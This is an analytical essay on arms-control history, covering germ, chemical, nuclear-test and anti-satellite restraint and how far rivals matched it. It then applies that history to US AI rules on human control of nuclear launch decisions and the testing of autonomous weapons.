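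The outside world got one large clue in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had advised the White House before the renunciation, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, which showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

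Firm evidence of the programme came only in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Leitenberg writes that American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted to it and promised to end it. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, but negotiations over access had collapsed by 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote. Zilinskas adds that under Vladimir Putin, officials again say the Soviet work was purely defensive.

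### Was the United States worse off?

Soviet cheating clearly left the United States worse off than Soviet compliance would have. But the "even if China cheats" argument depends on whether the United States was better off giving up its germ weapons than keeping them, given that the Soviets were building theirs either way.

Keeping the weapons would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, which had continued throughout the years when the United States had its own. It is also hard to see how they would have helped in a war. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems, sprayers for medium bombers and bombs that scattered smaller bomblets, could not have reached the United States apart from Alaska. The likely targets were Western Europe, NATO forces there and China. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an open attack on its allies. Against an attack that nobody could trace,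 biological weapons would have been as useless as nuclear ones, because retaliation needs a known target.

A defender of the old arsenal could reply that a president needs a less destructive option, because a threat of nuclear retaliation for an epidemic among soldiers in Germany is hard to believe. That argument has some force for chemical weapons, which work within minutes, but less for biological weapons, which take days to make anyone ill and so do little for an army under attack.

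Continuing the American programme would also have given the Soviets more to copy. Leitenberg says that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work visible in the American programme before 1969. He also says that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its biological bomblets, which the Soviets apparently acquired and used.

The record on defence and intelligence is less reassuring. Nixon had said that American intelligence would prevent surprise, but the United States learned the scale of the Soviet effort only from a defector, more than seventeen years after the treaty opened for signature. His renunciation may not be to blame, since National Security Council staff were describing intelligence on germ weapons as "necessarily very limited" before he made it. Still, the treaty gave officials a bad reason to relax.

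American defences also had gaps. When the United States fought Iraq in 1991, Iraq had put anthrax and botulinum toxin into bombs and missile warheads, but only about 150,000 of the nearly 700,000 Americans who served in the Persian Gulf received any anthrax vaccine. Nixon's order did not require that shortage, and it expressly allowed work on immunisation. Perhaps a military that still had its own germ weapons would have paid more attention to vaccines, but Washington could have bought the vaccine without keeping the weapons. Neglecting defences looks like a mistake, but giving up the arsenal, which was a separate choice, does not.

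### Did American restraint or deception encourage the Soviets?

The American renunciation might have provoked the Soviet expansion by giving Moscow a chance to lead in a weapon its rival had abandoned, which would make the case look worse for the argument. Zilinskas offers explanations that depend less on American restraint, including how Moscow saw its geopolitical position and how it decided which weapons to acquire. Soviet biology had also fallen far behind, and biologists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country "played the military card" to get support. Zilinskas dates the decision to expand the programme to 1969–1971. The Soviet documents from that time are still secret, and the officers who ran the programme have never discussed it except to deny it or its purpose, so any account of their motives is partly a reconstruction.

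From 1965 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive germ programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, according to Leitenberg, and the messages stopped by mid-year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever.

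In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" and thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

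Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists, and noted that Communist Party documents from 1986 to 1992 contain no mention of the American messages. Those documents are weak evidence about a decision made about fifteen years earlier, and the interviews depend on memory and honesty. Both conclusions could also be true, since the Soviets might have broken the treaty anyway and made more anthrax because of the messages.

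Wampler suggests that the later revelations about the CIA's secret stock also helped to motivate the Soviets. The stock became public in 1975, too late to explain a decision made by 1971, though the news could have helped Soviet officials justify continuing. Wampler also argues that the defensive research Nixon allowed could look like weapons work to Moscow, because it included studying how to attack with germs. The United States needed that research in case the Soviets cheated, but doing it made the American promise harder to believe.

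This matters for the invitation to reciprocate, because a rival that thinks your restraint is fake has no reason to match it. It doesn't change what the germ weapons were worth to the United States.

### Chemical weapons

The review that recommended giving up biological weapons did not recommend the same for chemical weapons. The National Security Council staff reported that Soviet chemical forces in Europe surpassed American ones. They also recorded an argument for being able to retaliate in kind. Soldiers who fear nerve gas have to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing, and an army that can use gas can impose the same burden on an attacker. Opponents answered that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack. Nixon renounced the first use of chemical weapons but kept the stockpile of about 30,000 tons of agent.

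The United States gave up its chemical weapons in stages. In 1985 Congress ordered the military to destroy its old chemical munitions by 1994. Many were obsolete and some were leaking, so destroying them made sense whatever the Soviets did. This first stage had little to do with restraint, because the same law cleared the way to replace the old munitions with new "binary" weapons, which carry two less dangerous chemicals that mix on the way to the target.

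President George H. W. Bush went further on May 13, 1991, shortly after the Gulf War. He said that once a chemical weapons treaty took effect, the United States would give up using these weapons for any reason, even in retaliation, and would destroy its entire stock within ten years. He dropped the earlier US demand to keep 2 percent of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty.

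The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. Unlike the biological treaty, it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The US Senate then had to approve the convention by a two-thirds majority.

The Senate debate over the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 was largely about a version of the "even if China cheats" argument. Supporters, including Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, pointed out that American law already required the United States to destroy its stockpile, so they argued that senators were deciding whether to press other countries to do the same. Opponents, led by Senator Jesse Helms, replied that countries such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea would stay out and that others would sign and cheat.

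On its own, that reply does not answer the supporters' point, since cheating would be just as possible if the United States disarmed without a treaty. The opponents had better arguments about the effects of the treaty itself. They feared it would create a false sense of security and lead Congress to spend less on protective equipment. They also objected to provisions on sharing defensive technology and trading in chemicals, which they thought could help a country like Iran. These are drawbacks of the invitation, the subject of premise 3, and a country can face them even if it was right to give up the weapon.

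The resolution before the Senate contained 33 conditions, and supporters removed five. One of the five would have stopped the United States from joining until Russia had ratified, and another would have stopped it from joining until China and several states suspected of having chemical weapons had ratified. Either would have let a rival control whether the United States joined. One of the remaining conditions committed the Pentagon to maintaining its defences against chemical attack. The Senate approved the treaty on April 24 by 74 votes to 26, and it took effect five days later. Russia ratified in November.

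Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes, in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, almost 29 years after Congress's original deadline.

The opponents' prediction about cheating came true. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia had supposedly destroyed its last chemical weapon, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its government had used sarin again in April 2017. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it suspected the country had more than 100 chemical weapons sites, far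 more than Syria had declared.

An American stock of nerve gas would have been little use in any of these cases. It would probably not have protected the victims, who were Syrians and Britons. The United States would not have used nerve gas against Russians over the attack in Salisbury, and when it punished Syria in 2017 it used cruise missiles.

### Why the cheating was bearable

The United States could tolerate cheating partly because it had other ways to deter an attack. Before the 1991 war, Bush warned Iraq of the strongest possible response if it used chemical weapons. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but used neither against the American-led forces. The United States still had its chemical stockpile then, so its other threats may not have been what deterred Iraq. But Secretary of State James Baker wrote in his memoirs that Bush had already decided not to retaliate with chemical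 or nuclear weapons and considered a threat to Saddam Hussein's government the best deterrent.

Deterrence does not stop an attacker who expects to stay hidden, so defenses such as masks, vaccines, detectors and hospitals matter. They are worth having whether or not a treaty partner is honest. Their funding is easy to cut after a treaty, when the danger seems to have passed, so a government that disarms first has to protect it.

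The most important condition is that the weapon was worth little to the country giving it up. That makes it risky to generalise from germs to frontier AI, which both governments consider extremely valuable. That condition can also change. Nixon's advisers were judging ordinary diseases that were slow and hard to control, but Soviet scientists spent the next two decades trying to engineer strains that would resist antibiotics and evade vaccines. Leitenberg writes that the Soviet stockpile still held only conventional strains in 1990. If the engineered strains had gone into service, Washington would have had good reason to repeat the 1969 review without knowing it.

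## What happened when rivals limited nuclear and space weapons by parallel announcements?

Germ weapons were worth little to the United States, so giving them up was an easy test of the "even if China cheats" argument. Nuclear weapons are a harder test because Washington and Moscow both thought their survival depended on them. But since 1958 the two governments have limited these weapons several times through parallel announcements, sometimes followed by a treaty. Some announcements were unconditional, and others held only while the rival did its part.

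### The test halt of 1958–61

Governments test nuclear weapons mainly to find out whether new designs work. In the 1950s they tested mostly in the open air, and the fallout made testing unpopular around the world. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop, and said it might start again if the United States and Britain kept testing. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. The Americans went ahead, and the Soviets resumed in September.

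That August, President Dwight Eisenhower offered in turn to stop testing for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin, provided the Soviets stopped too. American laboratories rushed through dozens of tests before the deadline. The Soviets tested twice in the first days of November and then stopped as well. The arrangement had no treaty and no inspectors. When Eisenhower's commitment ran out at the end of 1959, he said the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had promised not to resume unless the Western powers did.

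At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev's government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb on September 1. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest man-made explosion ever. Moscow pointed out that France, an American ally, had begun testing in 1960. But the Soviets must have spent months preparing for the tests while their diplomats were still negotiating a ban in Geneva.

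As Schelling had expected, the United States started testing again too. It exploded a bomb underground two weeks after the Soviets resumed but didn't test in the atmosphere until April 1962, partly because President John F. Kennedy hesitated and partly because the laboratories had let their preparations lapse. Kennedy said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

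That lesson is a little too broad. Eisenhower's policy was conditional, so the United States could drop it once the Soviets resumed testing. The harm came from the delay in restarting, which Washington could have shortened by keeping a test series ready throughout the halt. A government that pauses something only because its rival has paused needs to budget for staying ready to resume.

The two sides also had not agreed on what counted as a test. During the halt, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, secretly carried out 35 experiments in which nuclear material released less energy than a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower's government did not regard these as weapons tests, but Soviet officials might have disagreed if they had known about them.

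### Kennedy's pledge and Osgood's theory

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which proposed a method for winding down the Cold War. He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. A state using GRIT first announces that it intends to reduce tension, then takes a series of small steps on a public schedule. It describes each step beforehand, chooses steps that the rival can check, and invites the rival to reciprocate in whatever way it likes. It carries out each step on time and keeps going for a while even if the rival does not respond. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be bolder. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists firmly and then returns to the plan. It keeps its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack throughout.

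GRIT resembles a series of reciprocal unilateral measures, but Osgood set a lower standard than premise 1 of the "even if China cheats" argument. He accepted steps that would leave the first mover somewhat worse off if its rival did not reciprocate, as long as the risk was bearable, because a suspicious rival might not believe a gesture that carried no risk.

On June 10, 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, and announced new talks in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviets soon stopped jamming Voice of America, the US government's radio station. Within days, Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On August 5, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty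 banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The treaty had no inspectors, but each side could detect tests in the atmosphere from outside the other's borders. Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, and the negotiators could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviets had offered two or three. The treaty therefore did not ban underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades.

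The sociologist Amitai Etzioni examined this period in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He thought it supported the idea that small steps can start a series of reciprocal ones, but he acknowledged that some of the steps involved little sacrifice. American experts expected to need a year or two to analyze the results of the 1961–62 tests, and the United States could still test underground. The Soviets were probably about to phase out the bombers anyway. Etzioni considered the effect mainly psychological, and he described the experiment as partial because Kennedy slowed down that autumn as opposition grew and was assassinated in November.

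Etzioni may also have given the speech too much credit. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington. No one can say whether he would have signed the treaty without Kennedy's pledge.

### Gorbachev's unanswered halt

In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop all nuclear tests on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined in.

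President Ronald Reagan's administration refused to join the Soviet halt. It wanted tests to check that existing weapons worked and to develop new ones, it doubted that it could detect Soviet cheating, and it pointed out that the Soviets had completed a run of tests before stopping. Gorbachev extended the halt several times anyway. In 1986 he let seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, put instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. That answered part of the American objection, but the administration still refused. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt. The Soviets resumed testing after an American test in February 1987.

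Gorbachev kept up his conditional halt to nuclear testing for about a year and a half, even though the condition was not met. He could do so because the Soviet Union already had thousands of working warheads. The halt persuaded some Americans. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for most US tests for a year if the Soviets also refrained from testing, but the measure did not become law.

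Gorbachev tried again in October 1991, announcing a one-year halt when the Soviet Union had already gone a year without testing. President George H. W. Bush had told him a week earlier that the United States was "reluctant on testing". This time Congress responded. In 1992 it passed a nine-month halt, strict limits on later tests, and a ban from late 1996 unless another country tested. Bush opposed the restrictions but signed them because the spending bill containing them also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas.

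### The American halt since 1992

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 23, 1992. President Bill Clinton extended the halt on testing in July 1993, on the understanding that no other country would test. China tested that October, and Clinton kept the halt anyway. China stopped testing in 1996, the year the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has never taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

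Clinton could ignore the Chinese test because the United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, many times China's total. American laboratories could study their weapons with computers and with experiments that produced no nuclear explosion. If everyone started testing again, countries with less data would learn the most. The experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025), a Defense News report, argued against a full American test on these grounds, agreeing that other nations would follow and get a chance to catch up.

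Russia has kept its own halt on nuclear testing but treats it as conditional. It withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in November 2023 but said it would not test as long as the United States did not, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, has since said that Russia would have to answer an American test with "appropriate and proportionate" countermeasures.

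The American halt came under pressure in October 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he gave the order to the Department of War, but the Department of Energy is in charge of the warheads and constantly tests them in non-explosive ways. It was unclear whether he wanted explosions, missile flights or something else, and his vice president and defence secretary did not clarify.

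In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test with an explosive yield in June 2020. It said China had used "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock waves that seismometers pick up. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to invent excuses for new American tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*. The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty said it had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear explosion on that date. But its network may miss explosions below about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, so this does not rule out a smaller test.

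If the charge is true, China cheated, because it has signed the treaty and says it does not test. That alone would not make the American halt a mistake. China would have learned something from one small explosion, but the United States would still have had far more data. An American test in reply would not undo what China learned, and would make it easier for China and Russia to test openly at larger yields. The charge is a bigger problem for a policy of testing "on an equal basis", because that policy depends on what rivals do in secret. Under it, a disputed seismic signal could end a halt that the United States had good reasons to keep.

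Washington also worked on detecting nuclear tests, which made sense whether or not China had cheated. On September 30, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, set off ordinary chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel. NNSA (2026) says the experiment improved the country's ability to detect small nuclear explosions. According to Reuters, it focused on decoupled explosions.

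Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made a newer case for testing at a New York conference on November 18. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026) quotes him saying that the old tests also showed which trucks, radios and hospital machines survived a nuclear blast and its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics. He says the models that simulate these effects date from a time when transistors were thousands of times larger, so nobody knows what would happen to modern phones or power grids. His worry could be valid even though he sells military electronics. If he is right, the United States gives up more by not testing now than it did in 1992. But an underground test could reproduce only some of these effects. The continent-wide pulse he fears comes from an explosion high above the Earth, which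 the 1963 treaty bans.

Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that he expects a test by any major nuclear power to start a "domino effect" (*Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*). By late November 2026, the United States had still not carried out an explosive test.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

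The largest reciprocal unilateral measures in history came as the Soviet Union was falling apart. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed within three days. American officials worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and about what would happen to the weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan if those republics became independent. They worried most about short-range (tactical) weapons because these were small, widely scattered and easy to move.

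On September 27, Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The US would withdraw about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 short-range missile warheads from Europe and destroy them, along with another 400 stored in the United States. It would remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, take its long-range bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but his government was willing to do almost all of this alone, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018). Koch held senior posts in the US government at the time and later interviewed officials for a case study.

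The United States lost little by giving up these weapons. Some American generals believed modern conventional weapons could do many of the same jobs. European allies were increasingly unwilling to accept new ground-launched nuclear weapons. The Senate had voted that same month against funding three of the missile programmes Bush cancelled.

Gorbachev answered eight days later. American officials had just landed in Moscow to persuade the Soviets to reciprocate when the Foreign Ministry handed the team's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would give that evening. In it, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines, and would take tactical weapons off its ships. Bush announced more cuts in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, answered the next day with cuts of his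 own.

Some of the Soviet concessions were smaller than they looked. Gorbachev took his bombers off alert, but they were not routinely on alert. The submarines he withdrew were already due for elimination under an earlier treaty. He also had his own reasons to collect the tactical weapons, and the other republics would hand them over more willingly if they expected Moscow to destroy them. Yeltsin's shortage of money gave him a reason to make cuts too. The American announcement probably made the response faster and broader, but Koch's evidence does not show how much of it would have happened anyway.

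The parts of the package that depended on agreement did worse. Gorbachev offered to eliminate all naval tactical weapons, and to put those carried by aircraft into storage, if the United States did the same, which it refused to do. Bush proposed a treaty to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The two countries signed one, START II, in January 1993, but it never entered into force.

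The initiatives involved no inspections. The two governments sent each other progress reports, but the Russian ones grew less informative and eventually the exchange ended. Doubts about Russian compliance began within a year or two. The promises were also vague. When Gorbachev said that weapons would go to "central storage", many Americans pictured depots far from military bases, but he seems to have meant only that a particular directorate of the defence ministry would take charge of them. Koch reports that several Russian officials have since denied that the promises still bind Russia.

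Even so, most of the weapons are gone. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads at the end of 1990 to 10,979 four years later, although an arms-control treaty and the end of the Cold War also contributed. The Soviet Union had well over 10,000 tactical warheads in 1991, and US officials estimate that Russia now has between 1,000 and 2,000. Everyone Koch interviewed called the initiatives a success, because the United States had been ready to act alone and had expected less from Moscow than it got. They regarded partial Russian compliance as "far better than nothing". They were judging a policy they had worked on, but their reasoning is sound. It is premise 1 of the "even if China cheats" argument, with Russia in place of China.

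Neither president needed his legislature's consent. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, see this as a reason to remember the approach when treaties are hard to get through the Senate. But when the Senate approved a new treaty with Russia in 2010, it required the president to seek verifiable cuts in tactical weapons by negotiation. Koch reads this requirement as opposition to using Bush's approach again, which she doubts anyone will do.

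### From a promise to a treaty and back

President George W. Bush wanted fewer nuclear weapons and disliked long negotiations. On November 13, 2001, with Russian President Vladimir Putin beside him, he said that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads (those on long-range missiles and at bomber bases) from about 6,000 to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. Bush's defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, later told the Senate that the United States would have made the cut whatever Russia did.

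Putin promised to respond in kind but wanted a treaty. The Moscow Treaty, signed in May 2002, was very short and set the same range for both countries. It had no inspections of its own, did not require either country to destroy warheads, and applied the limit only on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. The United States got below 2,200 by 2009.

The cut succeeded as a unilateral policy, but it had a weakness as a way of reassuring Russia, because the United States could store the removed warheads and put many of them back. That freedom was part of the reason Washington gave up little by making the cut. The New START treaty replaced the arrangement in 2011 and added inspections. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

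New START was due to expire on February 5, 2026. By then its inspections had stopped, first because of the pandemic and then because Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for one more year if the United States did the same. He did not offer to bring back the inspections. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government did not formally accept, and the treaty expired.

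Trump wanted a better agreement that included China. That same month, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, and Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. For a time, the two countries may have had roughly what Putin had offered, but without a shared text that either could hold the other to.

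The restraint did not lead to talks. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on arms control and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). A Russian envoy blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability" (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). He apparently meant the ability to load stored warheads back onto missiles, which had also made the 2001 cut a small sacrifice. In October the Kremlin called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous" (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*).

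Washington had a reason to hesitate, because China's arsenal is growing and some American planners want enough weapons to deter both China and Russia at once. China has more than 600 warheads, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China says that the two larger powers should cut first. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the declaration in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not limit warheads or tests.

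Putin's offer was conditional from the start. Russia gave up nothing by making it, so when the United States didn't respond, Russia lost only the gain it had hoped for. The United States did not have to decide whether it wanted the limit for its own sake, but it seems to have decided that it didn't want it.

### Anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own old satellites and broke it into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter. China had done the same thing in 2007 and left even more debris, some of which will stay in orbit for decades.

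On April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. She invited other countries to make the same promise but did not make the American pledge conditional on theirs. The United States gave up very little. It had shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, and it depends more heavily on satellites than any other country, so debris threatens it most. The pledge also left it free to develop these missiles and to test them without hitting anything.

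Canada followed in May, then New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and others. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made the promise, including every member of the European Union. Most had no such weapon to test, but a promise still helps build a norm against testing. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9.

China and Russia voted against it. They complained that the pledge came after the United States had done its own testing, and that it did not stop countries from building or deploying space weapons. They prefer their own draft treaty, which would ban weapons in space and the use of force against satellites. The United States has long rejected that draft, partly because it offers no way to check compliance and would not stop anyone from stockpiling missiles on the ground.

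Cheating on the American pledge would be hard to hide, because radars in many countries would detect the debris. Through 2025 neither China nor Russia carried out another publicly known test of this kind. They may have had no need for one, since both had already shown that their missiles work. The pledge also covers only a small part of the danger. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

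### Comparing the cases

| Step | Did it depend on the rival? | Cost to the first mover | Response | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test halt, 1958 | Yes | Moderate | The other side joined | The Soviets resumed in 1961, then the US |
| US pledge on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Low | The Soviets joined | Became a treaty, still in force |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Yes, but extended without a US match | Moderate | The US refused | The Soviets resumed in 1987 |
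| US test halt, 1992 | In wording, but kept after China tested | Low | Russia held back; China stopped in 1996 | Still in place, but under pressure |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Mostly no | Low | Moscow announced matching cuts | The US complied; Russian compliance is in dispute |
| US warhead cut, 2001 | No | Low | Russia agreed to the same range | The US carried it out |
| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | No | Low | 36 other countries joined; China and Russia refused | No known reversal through 2025 |
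| Russian offer on New START limits, 2025 | Yes | None unless the US agreed | No formal acceptance | The treaty expired |

The five steps that required little sacrifice from the first mover lasted, at least on its own side. The first mover reversed two others, both conditional halts to all nuclear testing that stopped work its military wanted to do. Kennedy's pledge was also conditional, but it lasted. It covered only tests that everyone could detect, and it left both sides another way to test.

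The judgement that a step required little sacrifice is partly made in hindsight, and it would be circular to infer this from the fact that the step lasted. Several of these cases have better evidence from the time. The Senate had refused to fund Bush's missiles before he cancelled them, and Rumsfeld said that the 2001 cut did not depend on Russia.

The table is less useful for predicting whether a rival will respond. Moscow answered four of the five steps that required little sacrifice in some way, but it often promised things it had already planned or could no longer afford to avoid. China stopped testing in 1996, three years after Clinton ignored one of its tests, but only after completing a series of them. The United States asked both of its main rivals at once to join its commitment on anti-satellite tests, and neither did.

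Famous cases are also not a random sample, because historians write more about initiatives that led to treaties or collapsed dramatically than about those that faded away. Few people now remember that in April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and Khrushchev announced on the same day that they would cut production of the materials for nuclear weapons. The United States already had more than it needed, nobody could check what the Soviets did, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing. A fuller list would probably contain more cases like this. Some apparent successes may also be failures that nobody has discovered, since the West learned about Soviet germ weapons only when a scientist defected.

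## Which AI rules would the United States want even if China had none?

In most of the arms-control steps that lasted, the country that moved first gave up little. Three questions can help identify similar AI rules.

1. Does the rule prevent harm that the United States would suffer from its own systems?
2. Does the rule cost the United States military or technical advantage?
3. Does the rule's value depend on China doing the same?

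A rule passes this test if it prevents more harm than it causes, whether or not China has the same rule. China's choice matters because a rule that only the United States follows may lose its benefit, or do more harm than it would if both countries followed it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest example of a rule the United States would want regardless of China is that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise together that summer.

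The rule guards against a danger the United States has already faced. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show a Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews started their engines before officers, seeing no sign of an attack on satellites or radars, decided the alarm was false. An automatic system might have acted on the false warning without that check.

The United States gains little from automatic retaliation, because it keeps submarines at sea that could survive a first strike and fire hours or days later. A few American strategists have argued for it because fast missiles might kill the president before an order went out. The rule against automatic retaliation would make sense even if China secretly let software launch its missiles. A false alarm in China would then be more dangerous, and an American system with the same flaw would add to the danger.

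The United States had its own policy before it invited other countries to match it. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, said the United States would welcome statements from China and Russia like its own. Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16 that year and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call this the most significant of the talks' otherwise modest results.

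MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, conclude that neither side's adherence depended on the other's. This is easy to confirm for the United States, which had adopted its policy two years earlier. For China it is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a leader who insists on the Communist Party's control of the army has his own reasons not to let software control its most powerful weapons.

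China matched only part of the American policy, however, because the Lima statement does not cover the actions that inform a president's decision, as the 2022 promise does. A general who has five minutes to act on a computer's warning and a computer's recommendation may have only nominal control. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries go through the decision step by step to find where AI is most dangerous, and that they encourage other nuclear powers, including Russia, to adopt the principle. The United States has reason to keep its broader promise even if neither happens.

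### Autonomous weapons

Some rules in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, do better on this test than others. The directive dates from 2012, and a January 2023 update left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule does not ban weapons that choose their own targets or require a person to approve every shot.

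Much of the directive is about testing and review. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended, stays within a set area and can be stopped (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

An army would want these checks even if it had no rivals. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in a letter how it would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or killing civilians. He also asked whether adversaries might use such incidents to make the United States lose access to bases in allied countries. Testing takes time, but a weapon gives little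 advantage if an enemy can turn it against its owner.

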